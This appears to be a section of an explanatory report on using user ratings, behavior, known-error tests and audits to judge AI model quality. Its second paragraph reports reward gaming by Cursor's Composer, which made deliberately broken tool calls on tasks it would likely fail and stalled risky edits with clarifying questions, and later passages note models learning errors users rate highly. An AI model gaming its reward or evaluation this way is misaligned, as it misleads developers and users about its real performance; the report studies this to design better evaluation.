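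The link between behavior and satisfaction also depends on context. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) tested methods for predicting how satisfied people were with the AI summaries at the top of search results. Two methods with fixed assumptions about what each behavior means did worse than one that reasoned about the behavior in context. This makes sense because someone who clicks a link under a summary may doubt the summary or want to read more. Even accurate predictions of satisfaction would still have all the problems of satisfaction ratings.

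Behavior is also easy to game when it becomes a reward. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trained its model Composer on interactions with users. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, since these never earned a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's chatbot asked fewer questions after training on heart reactions, so either a rise or a fall in questions can come from gaming the reward.

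### Tests with known errors

An operator can test whether trust follows quality by asking people to rate their trust in a mix of answers it knows to be right or wrong. Participants should agree to this beforehand and get the correct answers afterward. Planting errors in answers to real customers would put those customers at risk.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports such a test with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each clinician saw 21 fictional patients, each with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it before learning whether it was correct.

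On a seven-point scale, the average of the three ratings was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones. The ratings so contained some information about quality, but the clinicians still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. They also rejected about one in six correct ones, if 50 decisions that were not recorded in time count as rejections.

In the published figures, trust ratings correlated with correctness at about 0.2, and decisions to accept or reject correlated at about 0.35. Behavior was a better guide to quality than stated trust in this test, though neither was good. Trust also fell by about half a point when clinicians found a case difficult, so an operator could mistake a run of hard cases for a decline in the AI's performance.

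If an assistant's accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent, average trust would drop by a tenth of the 0.77-point gap, or 0.077 points. Reliably detecting that drop would take about 9,000 ratings before it and as many after it, while an audit could detect the fall in accuracy by checking about 200 answers from each period. The ratings estimate assumes that ordinary users are as sensitive to errors as clinicians who got feedback after every case, which is probably optimistic.

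People with less expertise do worse. In an experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, high school graduates judged whether an AI had solved difficult science and math problems correctly. Everyone saw four correct and four wrong answers and could earn a bonus for judging them accurately. The published results imply these rates:

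| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that it was correct | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

With only 25 people per condition, most of the differences between the rows could be due to chance. But a developer can use a test like this to find out whether an explanation helps people tell good answers from bad ones or just makes them accept more of both.

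Known-error tests may overstate how well ordinary users notice mistakes. Half of the answers were wrong in both experiments, and people may be less watchful when errors are rare. Telling participants to expect mistakes also makes them more careful than they would be at home. If they still trust wrong answers as much as right ones, the operator has strong evidence that its ratings won't reveal such errors.

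### Alarms, release checks and rewards

The additions suit different uses:

| Signal | Cost | Privacy | As an alarm | As a release check | As a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | Low | Depends on what the user shares | Good for faults users notice | Weak | Favors flattery |
| Random audit | High | Auditors read conversations | Accurate but slower | Strong | Favors errors auditors miss |
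| Delayed judgments | Moderate | Operator must contact users again | Too late for sudden faults | Needs a long trial | Harder to game, but misses hidden harm |
| Behavior | Low | Continuous logging | Fast but ambiguous | Weak alone | Easy to game |
| Known-error tests | Moderate | Consenting participants only | Only if repeated | Strong for errors users might miss | Too few answers, and the system could learn the test |

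Even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can reveal a lot about a user. In the data that Sharma and colleagues used, each rating of one of Claude's answers came with the whole conversation before it, and Anthropic keeps this data longer than ordinary chats. Auditing a random sample affects fewer people than logging everyone's behavior, but those people haven't chosen to share their conversations. An operator can reduce the intrusion by asking for consent, but then it can audit only the people who agree.

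A release check has to distinguish versions that are nearly equally good, which is harder than spotting a bad one. Bodhwani and colleagues had an AI judge score conversations with 25 configurations of various models. The judge was given the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and its ranking of all 25 nearly matched the ranking from objective checks. But when two configurations' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, it scored the worse one higher 31 percent of the time. A developer choosing between two such versions would need a larger audit of both.

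Audits can correct the average rating without making the ratings safe to use as a reward. In the tax example, subtracting 13 points from every rating would leave the order of the answers unchanged, so training would still favor the same ones. A developer would have to train the reward model on the experts' verdicts instead. The developer would also need a new audit after training, because the new version may have learned to make mistakes that users rate higher than the old ones, and the 13-point correction would then be too small.
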